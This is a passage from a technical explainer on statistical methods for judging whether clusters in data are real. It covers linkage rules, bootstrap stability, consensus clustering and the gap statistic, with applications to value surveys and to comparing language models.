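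$$c=\frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)(t_{ij}-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)^2\,\sum_{i<j}(t_{ij}-\bar t)^2}}$$

A c of 1 means a perfect linear fit. For the five scores, c is 0.62 under average and complete linkage and 0.55 under single linkage, so the trees represent the distances poorly. Ward heights are in different units from the distances, so *Anytime Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) recomputes the heights of a Ward tree by average linkage before correlating them.

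A low c is a good reason to distrust a tree, but a high c is weak evidence of clusters. If the fifth person scored 100 instead of 8.6, that single outlier would raise c under average linkage above 0.99, although the other four scores would be as evenly spaced as before.

Analysts also use c to choose a linkage rule. The exam study used average linkage because it fitted slightly better than single linkage and clearly better than complete linkage. But rules based on averaging also scored highest in the tests reported in *Versatile linkage* (2019), so choosing the rule with the highest c may usually mean choosing average linkage.

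### Why no rule is best for every purpose

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved in 2002 that no method for producing partitions can have three properties that each sound reasonable. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, state them for a method f that turns a set of distances d into a partition f(d):

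- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the partition unchanged.
- Richness: for every possible partition, some set of distances makes f return it.
- Consistency: if distances within the groups of f(d) shrink or stay the same, and distances between those groups grow or stay the same, f returns the same partition.

The three usual ways of cutting a single-linkage tree each violate one of three conditions, which are richness, scale invariance and consistency. Always cutting the tree into two groups violates richness, because no data could yield one group or three. Cutting at a fixed height violates scale invariance, because the groups can change if the scale runs to 100 instead of 10. Cutting at a fixed share of the largest distance violates consistency. If the share is a quarter, the cut for the five scores is at 2.15, and the groups are {0, 2, 4.1},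 {6.3} and {8.6}. If the last person then moves from 8.6 to 20, only distances between groups grow, but the cut rises to 5 and 6.3 joins the first group.

The general proof starts from richness, which guarantees that f returns two groups for some distances and, for others, four groups made by splitting each of the two. By consistency, f must return each of these partitions whenever the distances within its groups are small enough and those between them are large enough. The proof then uses distances at three levels: tiny within each of the four groups, medium between the two halves of a larger group, and huge between the two larger groups. If the medium distances are small enough, f has to return two groups. Multiplying every distance by a big enough constant makes the medium distances large enough to separate the four groups. If the tiny distances were small enough to begin with, they remain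 small enough after the multiplication, and f has to return four groups. This contradicts scale invariance, which requires f to return the same groups after the multiplication as before.

Shai Ben-David and Margareta Ackerman replied in 2008 that the conflict comes from requiring a method to return a single answer. They instead proposed axioms for measures of clustering quality, which score any partition of any data. In their version of consistency, tightening a partition's groups and moving them apart must not lower its score, but another partition's score may rise more and overtake it. All three properties are compatible under this weaker requirement. Many different measures satisfy the axioms, so the axioms don't identify a best one.

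Kuroda and colleagues found another way to avoid the conflict between the three properties, which is to keep the whole tree. Shrinking the distances inside a group can reveal two subgroups, and a tree can include both the group and its subgroups. Versions of the three properties for trees are compatible, and single linkage satisfies them if tied groups merge at the same time. Complete, average and Ward linkage each violate at least one. But chaining often makes single linkage useless in practice. No rule performed best on all the datasets in *Benchmarking Minimax Linkage* (2019). *ClusBench* (2026) runs eight linkage rules on each dataset because typically at least one of them recovers the known classes reasonably well. Researchers who study values have no known classes, so they can't check which rule that is.

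Disagreement between linkage rules is more informative than agreement. If every distance within groups is smaller than every distance between groups, single, complete and average linkage must all recover those groups, because each rule finishes merging within groups before merging across them. If the three rules produce different groupings when cut to the same number of groups, the data cannot contain that many groups that meet this condition.

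### Comparing partitions with the adjusted Rand index

Measuring such disagreement requires a score for how similar two partitions are. The Rand index is the share of all pairs of units that the two partitions treat alike, either by putting both units in one group or by separating them. Since some pairs will match by luck, analysts usually prefer the adjusted Rand index (ARI). Let N be the number of pairs, A and B the numbers of pairs that the first and second partition put together, and S the number that both put together. Then

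$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{S-AB/N}{\tfrac12(A+B)-AB/N}$$

The term AB/N is the value of S expected by chance. For the two divisions of the five scores, N = 10, A = 6, B = 4 and S = 2. The ARI is −0.15, slightly worse than chance, although the plain Rand index is 0.4.

The ARI can mislead in two ways. Splitting one group lowers the score even if the two partitions otherwise match. For example, {0, 2}, {4.1, 6.3, 8.6} and {0, 2}, {4.1, 6.3}, {8.6} have an ARI of only 0.55. And a partition that puts everyone in one group scores 0 against any division into several groups, so a score near 0 can mean either that one analysis found no clusters or that the two analyses found unrelated clusters.

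Two clustering methods can also agree closely when the data form a continuum. *TyG-Centered Endocrine–Metabolic Architecture in Patients with Thyroid Dysfunction* reports an ARI of 0.75 between k-means and a mixture model, and 0.46 between k-means and Ward's method. The silhouette score was only 0.166, and the paper describes the patients' metabolic differences as a continuum.

### Reporting results over many analysis choices

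Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed that researchers run every reasonable version of an analysis and report all the results. For a cluster analysis, that means every defensible combination of distance, linkage and either the number of groups or the rule for choosing it. A useful report gives the share of combinations that returned each number of groups, including one. It also gives the median and range of the ARI between partitions with the same number of groups, and shows which decisions caused the differences. Some studies vary only one decision, as the Moral Machine experiment on dilemmas for driverless cars did with linkage. For studies that vary more decisions, *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) offers a way to measure how much each decision, and the interactions between decisions, affect the results.

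Including more combinations does not always improve an analysis. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) recounts a dispute over an analysis with 3.6 billion combinations, which a critic said overstated uncertainty because most of them were inferior. Hennig similarly argues that if a clustering method doesn't suit the aim, it doesn't matter whether its results differ from those of a suitable method. An analyst looking for gaps between groups has reason to include single linkage, while one who needs compact segments can leave it out. Analysts should decide which combinations to include, and give their reasons, before anyone sees the groups.

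Beijers, van Loo and colleagues (2022) carried out such a study on 688 patients with depression in *Investigating data-driven biological subtypes of psychiatric disorders using specification-curve analysis*. They ran 1,200 analyses of 31 substances in the patients' blood, each with a different combination of algorithm, distance measure and index for choosing the number of groups. They allowed 1 to 15 groups, then discarded any group with 1% of the patients or fewer.

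The median analysis found one group, but the number of groups depended heavily on the algorithm. All single-linkage analyses found one group, but only 44 of 144 complete-linkage, 43 of 144 Ward and 5 of 150 k-means analyses did. Analyses that found two groups often disagreed about who belonged in them. The two most common two-group solutions agreed on only 56.8% of patients, and the minimum possible agreement is 50% once group labels are matched.

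Beijers and colleagues also ran all the analyses on 500 artificial datasets in which the 31 measurements were unrelated. No number of groups appeared more often in the real data than in the artificial data. This lack of a difference is telling because real measurements usually correlate, and correlation alone can make algorithms report clusters.

Failing this test does not prove that there are no clusters. When the researchers simulated two cleanly separated groups, 65.5% of the analyses gave the right number of groups. The figure fell to 25.4% with ten such groups and to 22.8% with two groups and 20% outliers. When 426 healthy people were added to the real data, two-group results were still no more common than in random data, even though the researchers had chosen the 31 substances because their average levels differed between patients and healthy people.

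## Bootstrap stability and why stable groups need not be real

Stability analysis keeps the analyst's choices fixed and varies the data, the reverse of a multiverse analysis. If a group depends on a few particular respondents, it will disappear when the analyst clusters a slightly different sample, which is a good reason to distrust it. But a group can also reappear in every sample when the data form a continuum, so high stability does not prove that the clusters are distinct.

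### Hennig's procedure for scoring each group

The bootstrap imitates a new sample by drawing units at random from the old one, with replacement, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Some units appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all. Hennig used it to score every group separately, because the same partition can contain very stable groups and extremely unstable ones. R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, the manual page for Hennig's software, describes the procedure:

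1. Cluster the original data.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample and cluster it with the same method.
3. For each original group, take the members that are in the bootstrap sample and compute their Jaccard similarity with every new group.
4. Record the highest value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually 100 times, and average the recorded values for each original group.

In symbols, the score of an original group C over B resamples is

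$$\bar J(C)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\max_{j}\frac{|C_b\cap D_{bj}|}{|C_b\cup D_{bj}|}$$

where C_b contains the members of C drawn in resample b, and D_bj is the j-th new group. Suppose a group has 40 people and 25 of them are in the bootstrap sample. If the most similar new group has 30 people, 20 of them from the original group, the Jaccard similarity is 20/35, or 0.57.

According to the manual, a valid, stable group should average at least 0.75, and a "highly stable" one at least 0.85. A group between 0.6 and 0.75 may reflect a pattern, but its exact membership is highly doubtful, and a group below 0.6 should not be trusted. These thresholds are conventions. *Dissolution point and isolation robustness* (Hennig, 2008) gives some theoretical support only for a lower threshold, 0.5. The software counts a group as dissolved at or below that value. A group scores exactly 0.5 if it splits into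 equal halves or merges with another group of its own size.

In *Bootstrapping estimates of stability for clusters, observations and model selection*, Yu, Chapman and colleagues (2019) object that two original groups can both match the same new group, which inflates the scores. The effect is limited because a group that scores above 0.5 must make up more than half of the new group it matches, and only one original group can do that.

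Group size is a bigger problem because a very large group can score well by chance. Suppose an algorithm puts a random 90% of the units in one group every time. Two such groups share about 81% of all units and together cover about 99%, so the group scores about 0.82 even though its members are random. Single linkage often produces one very large group, which can pass the 0.75 threshold for this reason.

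### Co-membership, prediction strength and branch values

A co-membership matrix records the stability of each pair of units as the share of resamples containing both that put them in the same group. Gardner-Lubbe (2024), in *Bootstrapping Cluster Analysis Solutions with the R Package ClusBoot*, computed one for 30 psychiatric patients, using complete linkage, six groups and 1,000 resamples. The original tree put patients 7 and 13 in a group of their own, but the matrix suggested that they were very different. Patients 28 and 30 joined the largest group in more than 40% of the resamples, though the tree had placed them elsewhere. A single score for the whole partition would not have identified these doubtful cases.

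Prediction strength, a measure by Robert Tibshirani and Guenther Walther, tests whether groups found in one half of the data predict the groups in the other half. As Yu and colleagues explain, the analyst divides the units into a training set and a test set, clusters each into K groups, and then assigns each test unit to the nearest training center. For every test group, the analyst computes the share of pairs in which both units are assigned to the same training center. The lowest share is the prediction strength. If a test group of ten units is split eight and two between two training centers, 29 of its 45 pairs stay together, a share of 0.64. A common rule is to choose the largest K with a prediction strength above about 0.8. Prediction strength is always 1 when K is 1, so this method can return a single group.

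Joseph Felsenstein introduced bootstrap values for the branches of evolutionary trees in 1985. The software package pvclust adds them to dendrograms. It resamples the variables rather than the units and rebuilds the tree each time. A branch's bootstrap probability (BP) is the percentage of these trees in which it reappears with exactly the same members. A second value, "approximately unbiased" (AU), uses resamples of several sizes to correct a bias in the BP. Analysts usually highlight branches with an AU of at least 95%.

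For a tree of countries based on survey items, such a value is evidence that the branch would still appear with a different selection of similar items. It does not mean that the countries have a 95% chance of being a distinct cluster. If enough items measured the scale on which five units scored 0, 2, 4.1, 6.3 and 8.6, almost every resample would yield the same tree, and all its branches would get high values even though the units are almost evenly spaced.

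### What to resample

A bootstrap tests only the kind of luck that it imitates, so different claims about stability need different resamples.

| What the analyst resamples | Source of luck |
|---|---|
| Units, such as countries, people or models | Which units the study included |
| Respondents within each country | Who answered the survey there |
| Survey items | Which questions the researchers asked |
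| Prompts | How the researchers worded and framed the questions to a model |
| Repeated answers to one prompt | Random variation in the model's output |

A grouping of countries can easily pass a test that resamples respondents. If scores within each country have a standard deviation of 1 and each country has 1,000 respondents, a country's average has a standard error of only about 0.03, so the averages and the groups barely change between resamples. This stability rules out sampling error within countries as the cause of the grouping, but the grouping could still be due to chance in which countries or questions were selected.

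Resampling the countries is a much harsher test. With 60 countries, about 30% of bootstrap samples will contain at most one member of any given group of three, so a small group can get a low stability score even if it is well separated. Drawing 90% of the countries without replacement, for example, changes the data less. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) explains that too large a change to the data may destroy the structure, while too small a change makes any result look stable. Nobody has a good way to quantify the right amount.

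Bootstrapping items is difficult because there are often few of them. If the profile consists of ten value scores, each score has a 35% chance of being absent from a bootstrap sample, and clustering cannot recover groups that differ mainly on tradition when that score is missing. Resampling the survey items used to calculate each score avoids this, but most values in the WVS have only one item.

For language models, resampling repeated answers is the easiest test but also the weakest. A group of models may stay together in that test and still break up when the prompts change. If the profiles average over many prompt backgrounds, as those of Zhang and colleagues do, the analyst can resample the backgrounds. The analyst can also resample the models, but several versions from one developer may be near copies. These will keep forming a tight group, which shows only that they are related. Resampling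 whole model families instead of single models shows whether the other groups depend on one family.

### Why an algorithm can be stable without clusters

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, asked what stability measures when the sample is very large. They considered algorithms that find the partition with the lowest value of some objective, such as the within-group spread W in k-means. Instability is the expected distance between the partitions from two independent samples S and S′ of size n:

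$$\mathrm{Instab}(K,n)=\mathbb{E}\big[d\big(\mathcal C_K(S),\,\mathcal C_K(S')\big)\big]$$

Here d can be, for example, the share of pairs that one partition puts together and the other separates.

Their main theorem is that instability goes to zero as n grows if a single partition is best for the whole population. In a large sample, the objective is close to its value in the population, so the best partition of the sample is close to the best partition of the population. The same holds for a second large sample, so the two samples' best partitions are close to each other. The argument doesn't require a gap between the groups or the right value of K.

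Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 are the simplest example of stable groups that aren't real. For any K, the unique best k-means partition cuts the range into K equal intervals, so k-means is stable given enough data.

Symmetry has the opposite effect. If two different partitions are mirror images and equally good, which one the algorithm returns depends on the random sample, and instability stays above zero however large the sample is. Ben-David and colleagues give an example with two real clusters, one spread evenly from 0 to 4 and the other from 12 to 16. With K = 3, k-means has to split one of them, and the result is unstable because both splits are equally good. If slightly more than half the population is in the upper cluster, splitting that cluster becomes the only best solution, and the three groups are perfectly stable even though there are still only two clusters.

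A normal distribution shows how quickly a continuum can come to look stable. On one value scale, k-means with K = 2 cuts near the mean, and the position of the cut varies between samples by about 1.66/√n standard deviations of the scale. The average Jaccard similarity is then roughly

$$\bar J\approx 1-\frac{1.06}{\sqrt n}$$

This gives 0.89 for 100 people, 0.97 for 1,000 and more than 0.99 for the 95,000 WVS respondents in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Large surveys can therefore pass the conventional thresholds even when their data contain no clusters.

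In the 2010 overview, von Luxburg partly defends stability against the 2006 result. The theorem assumes an algorithm that always finds the best partition, while actual k-means can stop at different solutions depending on its starting centers. Switching between solutions usually changes the partition more than small boundary shifts do, and it can reveal that K is too large. For two well-separated normal distributions on a line, Bubeck and colleagues proved that k-means with suitable starting centers is stable at K = 2. At K = 3, it splits one distribution in about half the runs and the other in the rest.

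This defense applies to data with well-separated clusters and has little bearing on data that form a continuum. It is also weaker when analysts keep the best of many runs, because doing so removes most of the jumps and brings k-means close to the ideal algorithm in the theorem.

Another defense is to check how fast instability shrinks as the sample grows. Ohad Shamir and Naftali Tishby showed that, under certain conditions, instability multiplied by √n converges to a value that depends partly on how dense the data are at the cluster boundaries. If there are no data near the boundaries, that value is zero. In the normal example, the Jaccard score approaches 1, but √n times its shortfall from 1 stays near 1.06. A fixed threshold such as 0.85 misses this difference because it doesn't adjust for sample size.

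### How the shape of a continuum affects stability

When data have no gaps, the stability of a partition can depend on their shape. Dolnicar and Leisch (2009), in *Evaluation of Structure and Reproducibility of Cluster Solutions Using the Bootstrap*, ran k-means on artificial data with different shapes. An elongated ellipse gave stable partitions with up to four groups. With seven groups, only those at the two ends were stable. A square was stable with four groups, one for each corner, while a circle with four groups was completely unstable.

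They call the stable groups in the ellipse "reproducible" and reserve "natural" for groups that are dense and separate. Users of cluster analysis often miss the distinction. In the pair's 2007 survey of 198 marketing managers, more than two thirds believed market segmentation reveals naturally occurring segments.

Stability can sometimes detect a lack of clusters. Ben-Hur, Elisseeff and Guyon, in *A stability based method for discovering structure in clustered data*, clustered pairs of random subsamples and compared how each pair grouped the units they shared. With 208 points spread evenly through a cube, the similarities varied widely for every number of groups from two to seven, and the method correctly returned one cluster. But there are three equally good ways to halve a cube, so its symmetry may explain the result. Value data rarely have such symmetry, because correlations among the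 scores stretch the cloud of points in one direction and make it more like the ellipse.

### A stable partition of data with no clusters

DataScience+'s *Your clusters are stable. That doesn’t mean they are real* applies Hennig's procedure to an elongated cloud of data. It starts with 1,310 arabica coffees that professional tasters scored on aroma, flavor, aftertaste, acidity, body and balance. The pairwise correlations between the six scores range from 0.55 to 0.86, and the first principal component accounts for 74% of the variance. The article then draws 1,310 artificial coffees from a single normal distribution with the same variances and covariances, so the artificial data contain no clusters.

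K-means with K = 3 divided the artificial cloud into three bands along its longest axis. The author drew 100 bootstrap samples, ran k-means from 25 starting points on each, and matched the groups by Jaccard similarity. The average score was 0.925, well above the threshold for "highly stable". Scores for another 20 artificial datasets of the same kind ranged from 0.911 to 0.977.

The real coffees scored 0.963, which is within that range, so their stability is no evidence of distinct flavor types. Their three groups are low, middle and high on all six scores, as one would expect from cutting a single quality scale into three.

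Data with real groups scored hardly any better. Body measurements of penguins from three species scored 0.965, while matched artificial data without clusters scored between 0.82 and 0.956. The penguin score was only 0.009 above the top of that range and almost the same as the coffee score.

### Consensus clustering and its false positives

Consensus clustering, a popular method in cancer research, displays the co-membership matrix as a heat map. The analyst clusters many subsamples, sorts the units by group, and colors each cell by how often that pair of units was grouped together. Stable groups appear as solid blocks along the diagonal, and readers easily take these blocks for real clusters.

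The blocks can appear even when the data has no clusters. For about 300 points spread evenly over a disc, running K-means on 250 subsamples, each with 80% of the points, gives apparently stable blocks for two, three and four groups. Correlated data can be just as misleading. An artificial dataset with no clusters, but with the gene correlations of 202 glioblastomas (a type of brain tumor), gives four blocks as clear as those from the real tumors.

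John, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *M3C*, found that the method also favors large numbers of groups. They applied it to artificial data with one cluster, tried two to ten groups, and measured the share of ambiguous pairs, meaning those that were together in some runs and apart in others. This share fell steadily as the number of groups rose, so the method chose ten. This is probably because, with ten equal groups, about nine in ten pairs are apart in any single run, so fewer pairs can be ambiguous. A related method, based on matrix factorization, had the opposite bias and chose two.

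To correct for this, John and colleagues simulated data from a single normal distribution with the same correlations as the real data, then compared the stability scores of the real and simulated data at each K. They reanalyzed seven published medical datasets. A lupus dataset and a breast cancer dataset showed no significant structure at any K (lowest p-values 0.15 and 0.27), although the original studies had reported seven groups in each. The other five did show structure, but only the glioblastoma data gave the same number of groups as the original study, which was four (p = 0.0006).

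The glioblastoma result shows that a formal comparison can detect differences that the colored blocks don't show. But a low p-value here only means that the data are unlikely to come from a single normal distribution. A continuum with some other shape could also produce a low p-value.

### When instability counts against a grouping

Instability is more informative than stability, provided the algorithm has had a fair chance. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved that instability cannot be much larger than the share of the population close to the boundaries between groups. In von Luxburg's later summary, the bound is

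$$\mathrm{Instab}(K,n)\le 2\delta+P(T_\gamma)$$

where T_γ is a strip of width γ around the boundaries of the best partition, and δ is the chance that the boundaries from a sample stray outside it. In a large sample, both γ and δ can be small. If instability is still high, many units must lie near the boundaries, and the groups are not distinct clusters. The converse fails, because some partitions are stable even though their boundaries run through crowded regions. Von Luxburg considers such cases artificial and expects them to be rare, but even ordinary continua become stable in large samples.

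The bound assumes that the algorithm finds its best partition and that this partition is unique. When k-means used only one random start per resample on the penguins, the score varied between about 0.63 and 0.86 depending on the random seed, but with 25 starts it was stable. If a score is low, it therefore makes sense to try more starts before concluding that the groups are false.

Instability at one K is also weak evidence of instability at another. The data with clusters at 0 to 4 and 12 to 16 give unstable groups at K = 3 and perfectly stable groups at K = 2. According to von Luxburg, too many groups tend to give unstable results, while too few can give stable or unstable results, depending on small details of the distribution. If a study reports five types of people and only two have stability scores above 0.75, the evidence is against the five-way division, but the two stable groups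 may still deserve further tests.

Instability matters even when nobody claims that the groups are real. A developer might train one reward model per group of raters. If a new sample would produce quite different groups, it would also give many raters a different model, even though their values hadn't changed.

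## The gap statistic and the choice of how many groups

Most studies choose the number of groups by trying several values of K, scoring each partition with an index and keeping the K with the best score. This procedure can identify a continuum rather than separate groups only if the index is defined at K = 1. The gap statistic is defined there, so analysts can use it to compare one group with several.

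### Why some indices always give at least two groups

The silhouette of unit i is

$$s(i)=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

where a is its average distance to the other members of its own group and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. If there is only one group, b does not exist.

Another popular index, Calinski–Harabasz, compares the spread between groups with the spread within them:

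$$\mathrm{CH}(K)=\frac{(T-W)/(K-1)}{W/(n-K)}$$

At K = 1, W equals T, so the numerator of the Calinski–Harabasz index is zero divided by zero. An analyst who picks the K with the highest silhouette or Calinski–Harabasz value will therefore always report at least two groups.

Data without separate groups can still produce a high value. If scores are spread evenly over a range and the analyst cuts the range in the middle, the average silhouette is 0.63, and by a common rule of thumb anything above 0.5 is reasonable evidence of structure. For the seven people who score 1 to 7, the Calinski–Harabasz index is 15.0 with two groups, 16.7 with three, 17.7 with four and 13.5 with five. An analyst who chose the number of groups with the highest index would therefore divide seven evenly spaced people into four types.

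### How much a split reduces spread when there are no clusters

Under the elbow rule, the analyst plots W against K and picks the K at which the curve bends and starts to flatten. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) call the idea "statistical folklore". The plot includes K = 1, but it can bend sharply even when the data have no clusters. If scores are spread evenly over a range, the best K groups are equal intervals, and W is 1/K² of the total spread. As K rises from 1 to 4, W falls from 100% to 25%, 11% and 6%, which produces an obvious elbow at two groups. To interpret a bend, the analyst needs to know how much W would fall if there were no clusters.

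When a normally distributed variable with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 is split in two, the best cut is at 0. The upper half then averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the lower half averages −0.80. The variance between the two groups is the square of either average, 2/π, so the split removes 63.7% of the variance and leaves 36.3%. For a uniformly distributed variable, each half is half as wide as the whole and has a quarter of its variance, so the split removes 75%.

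With several variables, the best cut of a normal cloud runs across its first principal component. The cut does not reduce the spread in any other direction. The share removed is therefore 2/π times the first component's share of the variance, as Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013) show in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*:

$$1-\frac{W}{T}=\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

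where λ_j is the variance along component j. In the earlier example of ten value scores that all correlate at 0.3, the first component holds 37% of the variance, so splitting the cloud in two removes 24%. A study that found two "types" explaining 24% of the variance in such scores would have found nothing beyond the correlations.

### How the gap statistic works

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed comparing the fall in W with the fall expected in reference data without clusters. Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011), in *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, set out the calculation:

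1. Cluster the data into k groups for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and record log W(k) each time.
2. Generate B reference datasets of the same size, with units spread evenly over a box that covers the data.
3. Cluster each reference dataset in the same way and average its values of log W(k) with those of the others.
4. Subtract the value for the real data from this average.
5. Compute an error term, s(k), from the standard deviation of the reference values, sd(k).

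In symbols,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(k)=E^*[\log W(k)]-\log W(k),\qquad s(k)=\mathrm{sd}(k)\sqrt{1+1/B}$$

where E* is the average over the reference datasets. The analyst then chooses the smallest k for which

$$\mathrm{Gap}(k)\ge \mathrm{Gap}(k+1)-s(k+1)$$

The rule accepts another group only if it raises the gap by more than the error term. The rule can return one group because W(1) is the total spread.

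Because of the logarithm, only proportional falls in W matter. Gap(2) − Gap(1) equals the log of the share of spread that a split leaves in the reference data, minus the log of the share it leaves in the real data. For one normal variable and a large sample, that is

$$\log 0.25-\log 0.363=-0.37$$

Splitting the data reduces the spread less than splitting evenly spread data would, so the gap falls and the rule correctly returns one group. The same can hold for skewed data. The best split of an exponential variable, which has a long tail on one side, removes about 65% of the spread, compared with 75% for the evenly spread reference.

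### Why the reference box should follow the correlations

With more than one variable, the result can depend on the orientation of the box. Suppose a survey has two items that correlate almost perfectly, and the answers come from a single normal distribution. The points lie along a diagonal line, but a box aligned with the two items is a square. Cutting a square in half shrinks only one of its two directions, which leaves 62.5% of the spread. Cutting the diagonal line of respondents leaves 36.3%. The difference is

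$$\log 0.625-\log 0.363=+0.54$$

In a large sample, the rule rejects one group even though the data have no clusters. It doesn't stop at two groups either, because a third raises the gap by roughly another 0.2.

Tibshirani and colleagues fix this by aligning the box with the principal components of the data. The square then becomes a long, thin box along the diagonal. Cutting this box in half leaves about 25% of its spread within the halves, and the difference is again −0.37.

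Much weaker correlations also cause this error. When ten normally distributed value scores all correlate at 0.3, splitting the data into two groups leaves 76.4% of the spread. The same split leaves 92.5% in a reference box aligned with the scores, so the gap statistic rises by 0.19 from one group to two and wrongly favors the split. In a box aligned with the principal components, the split leaves 72.3%, and the gap statistic falls by 0.06, which correctly favors one group but by a small margin.

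A paper on values should therefore say which reference it used. Koepke and Clarke (2013), in *A Bayesian Criterion for Cluster Stability*, warn that the result can depend strongly on the reference and that much about this dependence is not well understood. The software's defaults matter too. In the widely used R function clusGap, the default box follows the principal components, but the default rule for choosing k differs from the one published in 2001 (R Documentation, *clusGap*). Two analysts who both report "the gap statistic" may therefore have used different procedures.

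### How the rule performs in simulations

*The elbow statistic* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) used artificial data to compare several ways of choosing the number of groups. The table shows in how many of 100 datasets each method found the right number. "Largest gap" means choosing the k with the highest gap instead of applying the 2001 rule.

| Artificial data | 2001 rule | Largest gap | Calinski–Harabasz | Silhouette |
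|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clusters, evenly spread, 2 variables | 99 | 11 | impossible | impossible |
| No clusters, evenly spread, 20 variables | 100 | 45 | impossible | impossible |
| No clusters, normal, 20 variables | 100 | 90 | impossible | impossible |
| 3 groups, 2 variables | 81 | 76 | 70 | 64 |
| 3 compact groups, 5 variables | 99 | 66 | 99 | 93 |
| 3 wide groups, 5 variables | 69 | 81 | 50 | 43 |
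| 5 groups, 20 variables | 100 | 97 | 100 | 98 |

The first three rows use a box aligned with the variables, and the others use one aligned with the principal components. The 2001 rule almost never reported false groups, while choosing the largest gap often did. *Semiparametric Elliptical Mixture Clustering for High-Dimensional Data* (2026) also prefers the 2001 rule, because with many variables the gap may keep rising as the analyst adds small artificial groups. However, the variables in the normal datasets were uncorrelated, so the perfect score in the third row doesn't show that the rule is safe for correlated value scores with a badly aligned box.

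In small samples, the rule's usual error is to miss real groups. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) tested it on 30 units in three equally distant groups, separated by 4 to 14 standard deviations. The rule often returned one group even when the separation was large. Thirty is a realistic number of units for a study of countries or language models.

The likely reason is that the rule stops at the first k where adding another group doesn't raise the gap by more than the error term. When three groups are equally far apart, dividing the data in two separates one group but leaves the other two together, so about half the spread remains. Dividing uniform reference data from a box around the three groups leaves about 57%. The gap therefore rises by only 0.13, which is about the size of the error term with 30 units. The rule stops at one group and never reaches three, where the gap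 would be much larger. Utro shows a similar curve for leukemia data with three known classes, where the gap first peaks at one group and next at four. Analysts should publish the whole curve as well as the chosen k.

Small groups are also easy to miss. Mohajer and colleagues simulated two groups with means five standard deviations apart and varied their relative size. The gap statistic found both groups only when the larger was less than about six times the size of the smaller. Separating groups of 1,360 and 170 units leaves 45% of the spread, but splitting uniform data in the surrounding box leaves 42%, so the gap falls when going from one group to two. A minority with distinct values could therefore make up a tenth of a country's population and go undetected.

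With many variables, the gap statistic can make the opposite error and give too many groups. Mohajer and colleagues simulated two groups of 50 units described by 100 variables. The units in one group varied widely on every variable, while those in the other were identical on all but one. The gap statistic gave ten or more groups in 995 of 1,000 datasets. Each further split of the varied group lowered W by about as much as a split of the reference data, but W was smaller in the two-group data, so each drop was proportionally larger.

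Without the logarithm, the method found two groups in all 1,000 datasets. But this version did worse when groups overlapped, and in the test with unequal group sizes it failed once the larger group was about twice the size of the smaller. Language models described by hundreds of answers could resemble the 100-variable case if some of the models answer almost identically.

Gap values are also easy to misread, because the 2001 rule depends on the differences between them. *The Gap Statistic can be misleading* (Merigo, Anfossi and Chicco, 2026) reports a Gap(2) of −0.40 for points placed along the edges of two separate squares, and advises against trusting the statistic when it is negative. But the study looked only at Gap(2). If the space between the squares is as wide as one square, and distances are squared as usual, Gap(1) is about −0.47 and Gap(2) about −0.21. Both are negative, but Gap(2)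 is higher, so in a large sample the rule would still correctly reject one group.

### Recent tests based on elbows and merges

Pérez-Reche's own method, ElbowSig, turns the elbow rule into a statistical test. It measures the bend at k by comparing the fall in spread produced by the k-th group with the fall produced by the next one:

$$\delta(k)=\frac{W(k-1)-W(k)}{W(k)-W(k+1)}-1$$

For one evenly spread variable, the bend at two groups, δ(2), is 4.4, which would look like a strong elbow on a plot. ElbowSig generates reference datasets as the gap statistic does and computes δ for each. The p-value for k groups is the share of reference datasets whose bend at k is at least as large as the one in the real data. A bend of 4.4 at two groups would be typical of evenly spread references, so the test would not count it as evidence of two groups.

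The method tests every k separately, so it can find structure at several levels or at none. In data without clusters, it wrongly found structure in 6 to 28 of every 100 datasets, or 0 to 10 after correction for testing many values of k. It is more prone to false alarms than the 2001 gap rule, but it doesn't stop at the first k that looks sufficient.

ElbowSig depends on the reference as much as the gap statistic does. Pérez-Reche applied it to 100 datasets with three compact groups in five variables, using Ward's linkage. With the reference box aligned with the variables, three groups were significant in all 100 datasets, but six were also significant in 43. Aligning the box with the principal components reduced the 43 to 14. The results also depend on the clustering algorithm. In genetic data on 700 people from seven world regions, with the box aligned with the principal components, no number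 of groups was significant with Ward's linkage, four and nine were significant with k-means, and five different numbers of groups were significant with a mixture model.

*Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* instead tests the merges in a dendrogram. An ordinary test of whether two groups have different means is invalid because the algorithm used the same data to make the groups different. The method therefore chooses each merge at random, with nearer groups more likely to merge, and uses the known probabilities to correct the p-value for the earlier choices. It then works up the tree and stops at the first merge of two groups whose means differ significantly.

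The thresholds for all the merges add up to 5%, so the chance of reporting too many groups is at most 5% if the tree has not already mixed members of different true groups. In 2,000 simulated datasets without clusters, the method reported false groups in about 0.6%, compared with 61% for the same procedure with ordinary p-values. The method also found the three equally distant groups almost every time once they were far enough apart. But on measurements of 107 penguins from three species, both this method and the gap statistic found only two groups.

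The p-values are exact only if the data are normal with equal spread in every direction. Correlated value scores violate that assumption, so a long, continuous cloud of points could produce a significant difference between its two halves. The paper gives a version of the test for unequal spread, but it requires the analyst to know the true variances and covariances in advance.

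## Comparing the data with data that have no clusters

The gap statistic compares the data with points spread evenly over a box, but value scores without clusters are rarely spread evenly. The scores correlate with one another, bunch at one end of the rating scale and often come from units with a common history. Each of these features can improve a clustering index. A null-model test therefore replaces the box with artificial data that have these features but no clusters.

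### The steps of a null-model test

Hennig and Lin (2015), in *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering*, describe a procedure that works with any clustering method and any index:

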